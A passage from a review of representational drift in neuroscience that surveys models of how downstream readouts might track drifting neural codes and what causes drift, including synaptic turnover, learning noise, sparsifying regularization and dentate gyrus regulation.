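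Morales and colleagues suggest that the difference between places and odours comes from what the brain needs to represent. Positions have a fixed arrangement in space, and a useful code for them should reflect it. The odours in their model have no such arrangement and only need to be distinguishable. In Qin, Farashahi and colleagues' *Coordinated drift of receptive fields in Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network models* (2023), by contrast, the simulated networks learn to give similar responses to similar inputs, and the geometry persists as the neurons drift. The suggestion would also explain why the odours' geometry changed in Schoonover and colleagues' experiment, since they deliberately chose very different odours. They cite work in which closely related odours did have a consistent structure, even across individual animals.

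Drift can also change a population's fine geometry while preserving its large-scale geometry. *Representational drift changes the encoding of fast and slow-varying natural scene features* (2023) reports that a decoder trained on one session estimated every feature of natural scenes significantly less accurately in later data. Drift changed which frames had the most similar activity, but did not significantly affect neighbourhoods of more than four frames. Fine distinctions such as local motion depend on the closest neighbours. A correlation between whole similarity matrices, like the one in Peters and colleagues' study, could miss such a change because the large differences between distant positions dominate the correlation.

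Other results fall in between. *Representational drift under spontaneous activity* (2025) examined recordings in which the neurons responding to a given stimulus changed from day to day. The angles between the responses to different stimuli also changed slightly, but these changes did not grow with time. A readout would then need to tolerate some distortion of the geometry, but not a growing amount.

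### Too few neurons?

Schaffer (2023), in *Stable geometry is inevitable in drifting neural representations*, argues that even the piriform result may come from recording too few cells. The argument concerns a network in which one layer of neurons sends signals to another. Let wᵢ be the weights onto neuron i in the second layer and let x be the difference between two input patterns. If the neurons respond linearly, the squared distance between the patterns in the second layer is the sum of (wᵢ·x)² over all its neurons. The weights form a "tight frame" if, for every x,

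Σ (wᵢ·x)² = c|x|²

where c is a constant. All distances in the second layer are then proportional to those in the first. The weights can change completely, and with them every neuron's tuning, without affecting the geometry as long as they still form a tight frame. Schaffer claims that this holds under very weak assumptions.

With random weights, the equation is only approximate. If the weights are independent and normally distributed, a squared distance estimated from m neurons is typically off by a fraction √(2/m). That is about 3% for 2,000 neurons but 18% for 63, the average number of units that Schoonover and colleagues followed per mouse. These errors change as the neurons drift, so the sample's geometry would appear to drift even if the whole population's did not.

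The simulation by Morales and colleagues is some evidence against this explanation, because they could observe every neuron in their model and the angles still changed. But they had reduced the number of neurons to save computing time, and only a small fraction of them responded to a given odour, so sampling error may have affected their result too. One way to test Schaffer's explanation would be to pick 63 neurons at random from a very large recording and see whether a geometry that looked stable in the full recording appears to drift in the sample.

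### Who would do the aligning?

In all the studies that realigned activity, the researchers found the map between days by using recordings from both days and knowing which target or position went with each pattern. A downstream neuron receives only the current activity, and nothing in these experiments shows that the brain keeps a copy of the old patterns to compare it with. For brain-computer interfaces, Gallego and colleagues propose that a computer could repeat the alignment from time to time.

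A preserved geometry would at least make the task smaller. If the important activity varies in only ten dimensions, a rotation within them has 45 free parameters, and a few familiar places or movements might be enough to determine it. Sylte proposes that downstream networks use the conserved geometry to correct for drift, but the abstract describes no circuit that does so. The synapses onto each downstream neuron may instead adjust as the activity rotates, without a separate alignment step. To find out, researchers would have to record an area and its targets together and test whether the connections between them change to match the rotation.

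## How could a brain keep a readout matched to a drifting code?

The error-driven learning rule that Rule and colleagues tested on parietal recordings requires the mouse's true position at every moment, which a downstream neuron does not receive. Rewards and mistakes give an animal some feedback, but too rarely to correct thousands of synapses one by one. Most proposed mechanisms therefore use signals from within the circuit, such as which neurons fire together. Nearly all the support for these mechanisms comes from simulations.

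### Self-healing codes

Rule and O'Leary (2022), in *Self-healing codes*, proposed that a downstream neuron could use its own output to correct its weights. This requires redundancy, meaning that the neuron receives input from many cells that fire at the same place. If a few of those cells change their tuning, the neuron will fire less at that place but still more than anywhere else, so its output remains a fairly good guide to which cells now signal that place.

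The proposal combines two well-known kinds of plasticity. Hebbian plasticity strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Homeostatic plasticity returns a neuron's activity to a set level when it becomes too high or too low. Rule and O'Leary's learning rule is

change in w ∝ δ(⟨xy⟩ − cw) − ρw

Here w is the weight of one input, x is that input's activity, y is the readout neuron's firing rate, and ⟨xy⟩ is the average of their product over all positions. The constants c and ρ control how fast weights decay. The term δ measures how far the variation in the readout neuron's firing has fallen below its target. When drift weakens the neuron's response to its preferred place, its firing varies less, so δ becomes positive and the weights increase for inputs that are active when the neuron fires. Once the variation returns to its target, δ is zero and only the slow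 decay ρw remains.

Suppose a readout neuron sums ten inputs, each with a weight of 1 and a firing rate of 1 at place A. One of them then starts firing at place B instead, and an eleventh neuron, whose weight is 0, starts firing at A. The output falls from 10 to 9 at A and rises from 0 to 1 at B. If the animal spends equal time at both places, ⟨xy⟩ is 4.5 for the new input and 0.5 for the one that moved. With c = 1 and ρ = 0, the new input's weight changes in proportion to 4.5 − 0 = 4.5, and the moved input's weight in proportion to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The new input therefore begins to contribute to the output, while the contribution of the one that moved slowly fades.

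Rule and O'Leary tested the rule on 100 simulated neurons that encoded position on a circular track. They first followed a single readout neuron while giving the 100 cells new random tuning one at a time, until the whole code had changed twice. With fixed weights, the readout neuron's response faded but its preferred place stayed the same. When the neuron could only raise its overall sensitivity, it offset the fading at first, but then its preferred place jumped to a random new position. With the Hebbian rule, it kept its preferred place through both changes.

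Rule and O'Leary then simulated 60 readout neurons that together covered the track, over a period in which the code changed completely ten times. The Hebbian rule alone eventually failed because it favours the places that cause the most variation in the input, so the readout neurons came to represent only a few places. They then added competition by dividing each neuron's rate by the population's average. This kept the neurons spread out along the track, but noise caused them to swap the places they represented.

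Finally, they added fixed connections among the readout neurons, which stored how these neurons' activities were related before the drift. In one version, the connections worked as follows:

τ dz/dt = −z + A(y_f − ŷ)

The drifting input alone would produce the activity y_f. The network predicts that activity as ŷ, using an internal state z that changes at a speed set by τ. The matrix A contains the covariances from before the drift, so the feedback strongly corrects errors along familiar patterns and does little to correct other errors. If neurons for neighbouring places normally fire together and drift silences one, the activity of the others helps to restore it. The Hebbian rule then uses the corrected activity ŷ in place of the neuron's raw output. A second version with a different kind of recurrent connection also worked.

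Rule and O'Leary converted these results into days by matching the simulated drift to Driscoll and colleagues' parietal recordings. In three mice, the similarity of a neuron's tuning to its earlier tuning fell with an average time constant of 45 days, in addition to about 30% day-to-day variability. The estimates assume one round of repair per day.

| Readout | What happened in the simulation | Estimated lifetime |
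|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Responses faded | About 10 days |
| Adjustable sensitivity | Neurons moved to random places | No estimate |
| Hebbian and homeostatic rule | Neurons crowded into a few places | A few months |
| Rule plus competition | Neurons swapped places | No estimate |
| Rule, competition and fixed internal connections | Neurons kept their places | More than a year |

The estimate of more than a year depends on the internal connections staying the same, so the mechanism needs at least one part of the brain that does not drift. Rule and O'Leary point to areas with stable tuning, such as the motor cortex, but they do not explain how the internal connections would form or how the brain would update them. Their rule also predicts that a neuron learns faster when its firing varies less than usual, and they say experiments still need to confirm this prediction.

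### Inferring drift from correlations

Micou and O'Leary asked how well any readout could follow drift without outside feedback. They used a decoder intended as a best case, not as a description of real neurons. It starts with the correct tuning of every neuron in a simulated population that encodes direction, then updates its estimates each day using only the correlations between neurons. If a neuron stops firing together with cells that prefer north and starts firing with cells that prefer east, it probably now prefers east itself.

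Correlations alone cannot determine the directions, because they would be the same if every neuron's preference turned by 90°. The decoder therefore also uses its estimates from the day before and an assumption about how neurons drift. It remained accurate long after a fixed decoder had fallen to chance, but its errors eventually accumulated because each day's estimates build on the previous day's.

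The decoder lasted longer when a few neurons jumped to new preferences each day than when all of them shifted slightly, even though both kinds of drift took the same time to scramble the code. A large jump is easier to distinguish from noise, and the neurons that did not change provide a reference. Larger populations also helped. N neurons give N(N − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so the evidence grows faster than the number of preferences to estimate.

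Micou and O'Leary then looked for jumps in real recordings. They attributed about 74% of the tuning changes in the parietal cortex to sudden jumps, compared with 58% in the primary visual cortex, where drift was slower. They had predicted that areas with faster drift would have more jumps, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.127), and the two experiments used different tasks. Finding jumps also doesn't show that the brain takes advantage of them, because a gradual change in a neuron's inputs can make a response appear suddenly by pushing the neuron past its firing threshold.

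### Drifting assemblies

Position and direction vary continuously, but a brain also has to store separate items, such as the memory of a particular shock. In a common model, each memory is an assembly, a group of neurons connected to each other so strongly that activating some of them activates the rest. *Drifting assemblies for persistent memory* (Kalle Kossio, Memmesheimer and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which every member of an assembly is eventually replaced by another neuron.

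Random activity or synapse turnover sometimes weakens a neuron's connections to its own assembly and strengthens its connections to another. Once the neuron fires with the new assembly, Hebbian plasticity strengthens its connections to that assembly and to the input and output neurons active at the same time. Homeostatic plasticity limits the neuron's total connection strength, so its old connections weaken. Because only a few neurons switch at a time, the remaining members keep the assembly working while the newcomers' connections form. Eventually none of the original members are left, but the same input still leads to the same output. The only signal this requires is that members of an assembly keep firing together.

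Manz and Memmesheimer (2023), in *Purely STDP-based assembly dynamics*, showed that a simple spike-timing rule can produce such assemblies. With the settings they used for drifting assemblies, two neurons' connection strengthens when their spikes are less than about 20 milliseconds apart and weakens when they are further apart. In a network of 72 neurons, the assemblies kept the same members at a learning rate of 0.1 but gradually exchanged them at 0.145. If the rate is too high, no assemblies form. The same plasticity can therefore both cause drift and maintain the memories.

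The model predicts that a neuron whose tuning changes has moved from one assembly to another. It should start firing with the members of its new assembly, and its connections to output neurons should change to match. Memmesheimer argues that the model explains experimental results on how fear memory representations change over time. However, other models could also produce a changing group of active neurons, and Manz and Memmesheimer's simulations track the assemblies without testing a readout.

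*Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability* simulates an output neuron that continuously shifts its weights towards whichever cells are most active at the time. As the group of active cells changed, this neuron kept firing more than a neuron with the same weights in random order. This is a fairly easy test, because the output neuron only has to respond to the memory, not distinguish it from many others.

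### Reactivation and a more stable area

These mechanisms can make corrections only when the relevant neurons are active. Sleep and quiet rest could provide that activity for memories the animal is not currently using. Fauth and van Rossum (2019), in *Self-organized reactivation maintains and reinforces memories despite synaptic turnover*, simulated a network in which synapses continually appear and disappear, with strong synapses less likely to disappear. During rest, the network's own activity reactivates the group of neurons that stores a memory, and their joint firing strengthens the synapses among them, including new ones. Brief daily reactivation was enough to preserve and even strengthen the memories. The simulation explains how a group of neurons can outlast its synapses, but a readout must also keep working when the neurons in the group change.

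But sleep may also change the code. In hippocampal recordings during long periods of sleep, the reactivated patterns gradually came to resemble those of the next waking session. Non-REM sleep sped up this change and REM sleep countered it. If downstream neurons adjusted their weights during the same reactivations, the code and its readout could change together, but testing this would require recording from those neurons too.

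Another possibility is that the hippocampus passes a memory on to a more stable area before its own code drifts too far. The conference abstract *Systems memory consolidation as an antidote to representational drift* (2026) describes a simulation of this with two connected networks, one for the hippocampus and one for the anterior cingulate cortex. The hippocampal network quickly formed a group of memory cells, which then drifted because the cells' excitability fluctuated. Its signals gradually produced a second group in the cortical network, which became stable. A single output neuron with fixed weights still decoded the memory reliably because the cortical group compensated for the drift in the hippocampus.

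In this model the output neuron never has to adapt, so the readout does not follow drift. The memory also has to reach the cortex in time. The result comes entirely from a simulation, and the abstract gives no figures for the rate of drift, the accuracy of the readout or how long it lasted. It is unclear whether the real cortex is stable enough. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex of trained mice changed their tuning only slightly over a week, but Peters and colleagues found extensive drift in four other cortical areas over 47 days.

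### Learning from everyday experience

A brain could limit how the code drifts, rather than have the readout follow it. Eppler and colleagues propose that statistical learning does this. It is the automatic, often unconscious process by which people and animals pick up patterns in their surroundings, such as which syllables tend to follow one another in speech.

In one account, random changes in synapses alter the overlap between the groups of neurons that respond to two stimuli. Uncorrected, these changes would make similar stimuli look different to the rest of the brain, and different stimuli look similar. But as the animal keeps encountering the stimuli, Hebbian plasticity restores the overlap. Individual neurons can still change their tuning, as long as the similarities between patterns persist. Because the encounters drive the correction, it needs no reward or error signals.

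The best evidence that experience guides drift comes from *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*. Researchers tracked neurons' preferred orientations for weeks while mice wore goggles that restricted their vision to a narrow range of orientations. The goggles changed the direction of the drift but not its amount. In the paper's network model, random changes in synapses cause most of the drift, and experience normally counteracts it. This fits the proposal, but the experiment measured the tuning of individual neurons and did not show that experience restores the similarities between patterns.

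Schoonover and colleagues' piriform results also fit the idea that frequent exposure preserves the similarities between odour responses. Those similarities changed over a month in which the mice smelled the odours only once every eight days, and daily exposure to an odour slowed the drift of the response to it. A direct test would be to present one set of odours every day and another set rarely, then check whether the similarities within the first set last longer.

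Even if Eppler and colleagues are right, a fixed readout can still fail when similarities are preserved, as in the example with three odours. Statistical learning would make the drift easier to follow, but the downstream neurons would still have to follow it.

### Restricting learning to a few dimensions

The activity of many neurons often varies mainly along a few directions, which researchers call a neural manifold. A readout that used only these directions would have far fewer weights to adjust. In *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, Godin and Thivierge (2026) simulated SPLiT, a learning rule based on this idea.

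The first step finds the main directions without any feedback, using a form of Hebbian learning called Oja's rule. For a single direction u, the rule is

change in u = η y(r − yu), with y = u·r

where r is the population's activity minus its average and η is the learning rate. Directions in which activity varies a lot gain weight, and the term −yu stops u from growing without limit. The second step applies the same kind of error-driven rule that Rule and colleagues used, but to the activity along these directions instead of to every neuron. In the basic simulation, each output needed 3 weights instead of 100.

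Godin and Thivierge trained a network to produce a wave that repeated twice per second. When they confined the network's activity to three dimensions, it learned the wave with SPLiT but performed poorly with FORCE, a standard method for training such networks. Both methods worked when activity could vary in all dimensions. SPLiT also needed smaller weight changes and performed better when the target signal contained errors.

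SPLiT reduces feedback-driven learning but still needs feedback, because its second step requires that target signal. If the code rotates within the three dimensions, Oja's rule cannot determine what each direction now represents. The directions of greatest variation may also have little to do with the variable that the readout needs. In the visual cortex, for instance, much of the variation comes from running and arousal. The simulation also did not reproduce drift over weeks, since the connections within the network never changed and the shifts in its activity came mainly from feedback during learning. Godin and Thivierge present SPLiT as an abstract account of what plasticity could achieve, because the second step uses information that a single synapse would not have.

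### Fast drift and unused memories

A readout can learn from its own output only if that output is mostly right. If too many inputs change between repairs, the learning rule will strengthen the wrong synapses and make the errors permanent. Rule and O'Leary normally applied their learning rule after about 5% of the code had changed. The version with predictive feedback remained stable at up to about five times that interval, then broke down. With a time constant of 45 days, as in the parietal recordings, that limit would be roughly 11 days between repairs. Real recordings are noisier than the simulation, so the true limit could be shorter.

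Memories that an animal rarely uses are therefore at the greatest risk. At the parietal rate, drift would halve the similarity of a neuron's tuning to its earlier tuning in about a month. Unless sleep or rest reactivated the memory first, the readout would have to correct for all of that change at once. The sudden jumps that Micou and O'Leary describe are easy to correct when only a few neurons change, because the others still provide a reference, but a large change in most of the population between two sessions leaves no such reference.

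Some errors can also build up despite frequent repair. In simulations of a circular track, the whole readout slowly rotated, because every neuron kept the same relationship to its neighbours while their preferred places moved around the circle. The readout did not rotate in a T-shaped maze, which has distinct ends and a fork. An animal could probably correct this rotation with an occasional landmark or reward, which is far less feedback than a constant record of its position.

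### Evidence from living animals

No one appears to have published observations of readout weights changing to track drift in a living animal. In June 2026, Micou and O'Leary still called for simultaneous recordings of a drifting population and the population that reads it out. Peters and colleagues recorded several cortical areas in the same mice but did not test whether the connections between those areas had adapted.

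If a fixed readout of the recorded neurons fails, that is weak evidence that the brain adapts its readout, because a fixed readout of the whole population might still work, as Natrajan and Fitzgerald showed. Adaptation may also be less necessary than it seems. In the simulations in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, network activity coordinated changes in the cells' excitability, which kept the population code stable without any synaptic change.

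A convincing experiment would have to follow the same neurons in two connected areas for weeks. If the downstream neurons kept their tuning while their inputs drifted, researchers could fit weights that predict downstream activity from upstream activity on the first day and test them later. If the old weights no longer worked, that would suggest the connections had changed, although unrecorded inputs could produce the same result. Researchers could then block plasticity in the downstream area. If plasticity keeps the readout working, the downstream neurons should lose their tuning as the upstream code drifts, whereas a readout that relies on a stable direction in upstream activity should be unaffected.

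## Why do representations drift at all?

Drift can leave behaviour unchanged because many different sets of connections perform the same task equally well. This redundancy allows drift but does not cause it, so researchers have looked for processes that keep changing the connections. The main candidates are random changes in synapses, noise in learning, and a slow pull towards codes that use fewer neurons. Recent experiments suggest that some circuits also regulate how much their targets drift. It is less clear whether drift benefits the animal.

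### Different weights, same output

A two-layer linear network gives the same output, W₂W₁x, if W₁ becomes QW₁ and W₂ becomes W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix. Suppose two hidden units copy the network's two inputs, and the output subtracts the second from the first, so W₂ = (1, −1). If Q adds the second unit's activity to the first unit's, the output stays the same when W₂ becomes (1, −2).

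| Input | Old hidden activity | New hidden activity | Network's output, before and after | Old readout (1, −1) of new activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (4, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (4, 3) | −2 | 1 |

The network works as before, but a readout that a researcher fitted to the old hidden activity now gives both inputs a positive score, so the score's sign no longer separates them.

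*Not all solutions are created equal* derives every set of weights that solves a given task in such a network. Q alone cannot produce all of these solutions, because the hidden layer can also carry information that the task does not need, as long as the second layer cancels it out. Hidden activity can therefore take almost any form. For example, the researchers chose weights that made the hidden activity trace the shape of an elephant while the network still correctly placed items in a hierarchy.

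Among the solutions whose weights are as small as the task allows, the hidden activity can only rotate or reflect. A fixed readout still fails, but the similarities between activity patterns stay the same, as they nearly did in Peters and colleagues' recordings from mouse cortex. If the weights can be larger, the similarities can change too.

Noisy connections favour constrained solutions. If random noise affects both layers of weights, the expected error is, apart from scaling factors,

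error = constant + |W₁X|² + |W₂|²

where X contains all the inputs. Noise in the second layer does more damage when hidden activity, W₁X, is large, and noise in the first layer does more damage when W₂ is large. Minimising the sum of the two fixes the similarities between hidden patterns. Noise in the inputs has no such effect, because the damage depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same however the two layers divide the work. Since real synapses are noisy, this could help explain why some brain areas keep their geometry while individual neurons drift. The proof covers only linear networks, but nonlinear networks trained to recognise handwritten digits showed similar freedom in their hidden activity and a similar sensitivity to noisy weights.

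The output stays the same only if the second layer keeps adjusting. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes a simulation in which the whole network kept learning and its error stayed low as the hidden layer drifted. When the researchers froze the readout weights and let the hidden weights change at random, performance became much worse.

### Unstable synapses

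Synapses change even without any obvious learning. In the auditory cortex of mice, dendritic spines, the small protrusions that receive most excitatory synapses, grow and shrink over days to months, and larger spines change by larger amounts. Morales and colleagues included such changes in their simulated olfactory cortex. The strength J of each synapse follows

dJ/dt = ω(μ − J) + σJξ(t)

The first term pulls the synapse towards an average strength μ at a rate ω. The second adds noise ξ(t), scaled by σ and by the synapse's current strength. Neither term depends on whether the animal can still recognise an odour.

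The team added a faster process, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, that operates only while an odour is present, and then copied the schedule of Schoonover and colleagues' experiment. The simulated responses rotated by an average of 1.3° per day, the same as in the mice. About 7.3% of neurons kept a stable response to a given odour, compared with 6.6% in the mice. But the simulation drifted too slowly by another measure, as the R² between response strengths 32 days apart was 0.35, compared with 0.08 in the mice.

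Presenting an odour more often slowed the simulated drift, as it did in the mice, because each presentation lets the fast plasticity reverse some of the random change. Van der Veldt and colleagues likewise argue that synaptic turnover cannot be the sole cause of drift, because without some opposing process it would eventually erase what the animal had learned.

*Representational drift reflects ongoing balancing of stochastic changes by Hebbian learning* compared two kinds of correlation between neurons in mouse auditory cortex. Signal correlation measures how similarly two neurons respond to a range of sounds, and noise correlation measures how much they fluctuate together when the same sound is repeated. Signal correlations predicted later noise correlations, which suggests that neurons that fired together became more strongly connected. In linear network models, this pattern appeared only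 when Hebbian learning balanced random synaptic changes.

### Noise in learning

Learning opposes drift in these models, but it can also cause drift. An animal that has mastered a task may keep learning from each new experience, and in a redundant network nothing corrects changes that leave performance the same.

The networks that Qin and colleagues studied learn to give similar responses to similar inputs, so rotating all the responses together produces an equally good solution. When the team added noise to each synaptic update, the responses of a linear network kept rotating, at a rate of about

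D ≈ ¼ησ² Σ 1/λᵢ²

Here D is a diffusion constant, which measures how fast the squared angle of rotation grows. η is the learning rate, σ² is the size of the noise, and λᵢ is the variance of the inputs along the i-th direction that the network represents. Drift is fastest when the inputs vary little in one of those directions. In one simulation the three variances were 4.5, 3.5 and 1, and the term for the smallest accounts for 88% of the sum.

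The team also simulated neurons that cannot fire below zero and gave them stimuli arranged in a ring. Each neuron came to respond to one part of the ring, much like a place cell. For a single neuron, the preferred position moved around the ring with

D ≈ η²/2 + 8ησ²

The first term arises because the network learns from one randomly chosen stimulus at a time, so it remains even if σ² is zero. In larger populations, neurons fell silent and became active again, and the most strongly tuned ones drifted least. The neurons' preferred positions also stayed more evenly spaced than if each neuron had drifted independently.

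*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) examines drift caused only by the random choice of training examples. The network is linear and learns to reproduce its input by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example to reduce the error. A penalty, γ, discourages large weights, so only rotations of the hidden activity leave the total loss unchanged.

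Imagine the trained network at the bottom of a valley whose floor consists of equally good solutions. Each example pushes the weights slightly up one side, and later examples bring them back. The updates can also move the weights along the floor, where nothing brings them back. This sideways movement is zero when the weights lie exactly on the floor and grows with their distance from it. The squared distance is typically proportional to η, and the squared sideways step is proportional to η² times that, so the rate of drift is proportional to η³. For n independent inputs of equal variance,

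D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / [16(1 − γ)]

Halving the learning rate would therefore make drift per example eight times slower. In Qin and colleagues' formulas, the same change would halve the drift from synaptic noise and quarter the drift from random sampling. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, sampling noise rotates responses within the dimensions they already occupy, while independent noise at each synapse would also move them into new ones.

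Pashakhanloo and Koulakov found that the representation of a frequently presented stimulus drifts more slowly than those of other stimuli, and they compare this with the slower drift of familiar odours in the piriform cortex. In a large network, if one stimulus made up half of all presentations, their formulas would give it a diffusion constant about 46% as large as that of the other stimuli.

The match with the piriform cortex is only partial, however. In the same formulas, presenting one stimulus more often makes every stimulus drift faster than if all were equally frequent. When the frequent stimulus makes up half of all presentations, even it drifts more than three times as fast per example. In the mice, by contrast, drift in the response to a familiar odour sped up when daily exposure stopped. The model by Morales and colleagues explains this better, because in it exposure reduces drift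 in absolute terms.

The noise may also come from neurons that temporarily fail to respond. Aitken and colleagues compared several kinds of noise in networks that classify images. Randomly switching off whole units produced drift most like that in the mouse visual cortex, where activity changed most in the directions in which it was already strongest. The most active neurons in the mice also tended to become less active later. Some of that decline would occur without drift, because chance partly determines which neurons rank highest in a session.

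### A slow pull towards sparser codes

In the explanations so far, noise moves the network among equally good solutions without favouring any of them. In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024) found that noise can also move the network in a consistent direction.

Researchers trained a network to predict what an agent moving along a corridor would see next, and many of its hidden units became tuned to position. The error soon levelled off, but they continued training for much longer while adding noise to the weights. The share of units that responded to any input slowly fell, while the average unit came to carry more information about position.

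Ratzon and colleagues explain this with a network that has only two weights, x and y, and an error of (xy)². The error is zero whenever y = 0, whatever the value of x, but it rises more steeply on either side when x is large. Suppose x is 10 and noise has moved y from 0 to 0.1. Gradient descent then changes the weights in proportion to

change in x ∝ −2xy² = −0.2

change in y ∝ −2x²y = −20

The large change in y cancels the noise. The small change in x depends on y², so it reduces x whether the noise made y positive or negative. Over many updates, x shrinks and the network moves to where the same noise causes less error. In the larger network, small changes in the weights of a silent unit have no effect on the output, so the noise moves the network toward solutions with more silent units.

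The team ran 1,151 simulations with different tasks, learning rules and types of noise, and nearly all showed a quick improvement in performance followed by slow, directed change. When the noise affected the target outputs instead of the weights, activity became sparser but fewer units fell silent. With ordinary gradient descent and no noise, nothing changed after the initial learning.

Once the representation was as sparse as it could become, units kept changing their tuning without any overall trend. When Ratzon and colleagues ran Qin and colleagues' published code, they found a period in which units fell silent before the steady drift that Qin and colleagues had described. Directed and undirected drift may therefore dominate at different stages of the same process.

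Recordings from the hippocampus fit this sequence. In four sets of recordings from CA1 in mice or rats, lasting from 200 minutes to 11 days, the number of active cells or the share of place cells fell while the average cell became more informative about position. In three of the four, the animals started in an unfamiliar environment. In a fifth set, recorded by Geva and colleagues, the mice had already spent six to nine days in the environment, and both measures stayed constant. But animals may also move differently as a place becomes familiar, so the recordings do not show that noise caused the change.

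### Telling the causes apart

All of these processes could operate at once. The best way to separate them would be to keep an animal away from a place or stimulus and then test its neurons again. Drift from synaptic turnover should continue during the break, while drift from learning should slow or stop. It might only slow, because learning about other things can change the same synapses.

Experiments suggest that the cause of drift varies between brain areas. In the hippocampus, Khatib and colleagues found that representations drifted more the longer mice spent on a track, which points to learning. In the piriform cortex, responses to odours that mice rarely smelled drifted faster than responses to familiar ones, which points to turnover that exposure counteracts. In the prefrontal cortex, tuning changed by the same small amount over a week whether or not the mice practised. The goggle experiment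 in *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* also points to turnover, because restricting what the mice saw changed the direction of drift but not its amount.

Elapsed time and experience may both cause drift, even in the same cells. In Geva and colleagues' experiment, elapsed time changed how active hippocampal cells were, while experience changed where in the environment they fired.

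A pull towards sparser codes should produce a trend in the number of active cells, and this trend should fade as the animal becomes familiar with the environment. Undirected drift would leave that number roughly constant. Researchers could separate sampling noise from synaptic noise by testing whether activity spreads into new dimensions, though this would require recording a large share of the population. Changing the learning rate would be another test, but it is much harder in an animal than in a simulation.

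### A circuit that regulates drift

Inputs from another area can also control how much a population drifts. In the October 2026 version of their preprint, GoodSmith and colleagues report that inhibiting granule cells, a main type of excitatory neuron in the dentate gyrus, markedly reduced drift in CA1 as mice repeatedly visited familiar virtual environments. Researchers think these cells help the brain distinguish similar experiences.

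An earlier version of the preprint, *Complementary regulation of memory flexibility and stabilization*, describes how the team gave cells in the dentate gyrus an engineered receptor that allows a drug to inhibit them, then imaged CA1 while mice explored virtual environments with their heads held still. Inhibiting granule cells made CA1's spatial maps more stable in familiar environments but not in new ones. Inhibiting mossy cells, another excitatory type, made the maps less stable in new environments but not in familiar ones. Because the two manipulations had opposite effects, a general disturbance of the dentate gyrus is unlikely to explain the result.

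GoodSmith and colleagues also found that drift was concentrated around transitions between episodes, a mouse's separate experiences in one environment, and did not build up continuously during each one. In their simplest forms, none of the models above predicts this. Synaptic turnover should continue at all times, and noise in learning should cause drift to accumulate while the animal explores. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Khatib and colleagues' result, unless a longer stay on the track contained more such transitions.

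The experiment shows that drift in CA1 is not simply an unavoidable property of CA1 neurons. It does not rule out synaptic noise or learning as sources of drift. Random changes in synapses might still determine how the CA1 code changes, with granule cells determining when it can change.

### Does drift record when things happened?

GoodSmith and colleagues propose that drift gives repeated experiences of the same place distinct representations. Rubin, Geva and colleagues (2015) had already proposed a related function in *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory*. If the set of active cells changes gradually, two events on the same day will share more cells than two a week apart. This could help an animal remember which events happened close together and avoid confusing similar events from different days.

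The team imaged more than 1,000 CA1 cells in each of five mice, every other day for two weeks. On each of these eight days, the mice ran on one track in the morning and another in the afternoon. The tracks differed in shape, texture, smell and reward flavour. The mice had already spent 8 to 11 days on both, which reduced the chance that ordinary learning would explain later changes.

A decoder trained on other data from the same track identified the recording day from the activity in a single three-minute trial 98% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. A second decoder, trained on one track and tested on the other, was right 58% of the time. When the team removed all training data from the correct day, this second decoder chose a neighbouring recording day in 75% of trials, so the code must have changed gradually. A third decoder, which used data from both tracks, put all eight days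 in the right order in every mouse.

These results show that CA1 activity contains information about time, and that part of this information is common to different places, but not that the mice use it. Any code that changes gradually carries such information, even if random synaptic turnover causes the change. The morning and afternoon sessions could also share features unrelated to memory, such as the focus of the microscope, although the number and size of the calcium signals stayed steady over the two weeks.

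Inhibiting granule cells to reduce drift could test whether drift helps mice remember when events happened. If it does, the mice should become worse at telling which of two visits was more recent, but not at remembering the place itself. A control experiment would have to show that the inhibition had not impaired memory in some other way.

### Does drift make room for new learning?

A network that cannot change its old representations may have trouble learning anything new. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained image-recognition networks on a series of tasks using four methods. After each task, they showed the networks the same images from the first task and measured how the networks' activity had changed.

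| Method | Protection of earlier tasks | Performance | Change in old representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | Learned new tasks, forgot old ones | Large, but accompanied by forgetting |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalty for changing important weights | Learned later tasks poorly | Almost none |
| Learning without Forgetting | Penalty for changing the network's outputs | Learned new tasks, kept some accuracy on old ones | Intermediate |
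| Experience replay | Stored examples from old tasks, mixed into training | Learned new tasks and best retained old ones | Gradual drift |

Replay also worked in a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, trained on 18 cognitive tasks. Accuracy stayed at 95% or higher in almost every test. But after 17 further tasks, the correlation between the network's original and later activity during a trial had fallen to 0.59. The timing of individual units' activity changed more (correlation 0.43) than their average activity (0.63).

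The four methods differ in too many ways to show that drift itself matters. Si and Qin therefore kept the replay method and added a penalty for changing the representation of the first task. The stronger the penalty, the less the representation drifted. The network stayed accurate on the first task but became worse at learning new ones.

This is the best evidence here that suppressing drift can do harm, but it does not show that drift is useful in itself. The penalty may have blocked weight changes that the network needed for new tasks, and drift may be only a side effect of those changes. Si and Qin acknowledge this, and add that some other penalty might suppress drift with less harm. To settle the question, they propose comparing networks that drift by different amounts but match in memory of old tasks, learning of new ones and total weight change.

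Natrajan and Fitzgerald argue more directly that drift can be beneficial. In their simulations, a network drifts at random while performing its task perfectly, so new learning cannot explain the results. Drift alone could make the network's memories more robust and their representations less alike, which would reduce interference. These results do not establish that drift in real brains evolved for that purpose, or that its benefits outweigh the burden of keeping readouts up to date.

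van der Veldt and colleagues regard drift as a by-product of a brain that balances stability with the ability to learn. Some techniques that keep artificial networks able to learn fit this view. They reset some weights or pull them back towards their starting values, much like synaptic turnover. This helps the network learn new tasks but also changes its representations of old ones. Here the technique provides the benefit, and drift comes with it.

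In simulations, redundancy and noise produce drift even when it has no use, so the view that drift is a by-product needs fewer assumptions. The claim that drift is useful requires evidence that having less drift causes an animal to remember or learn less well.

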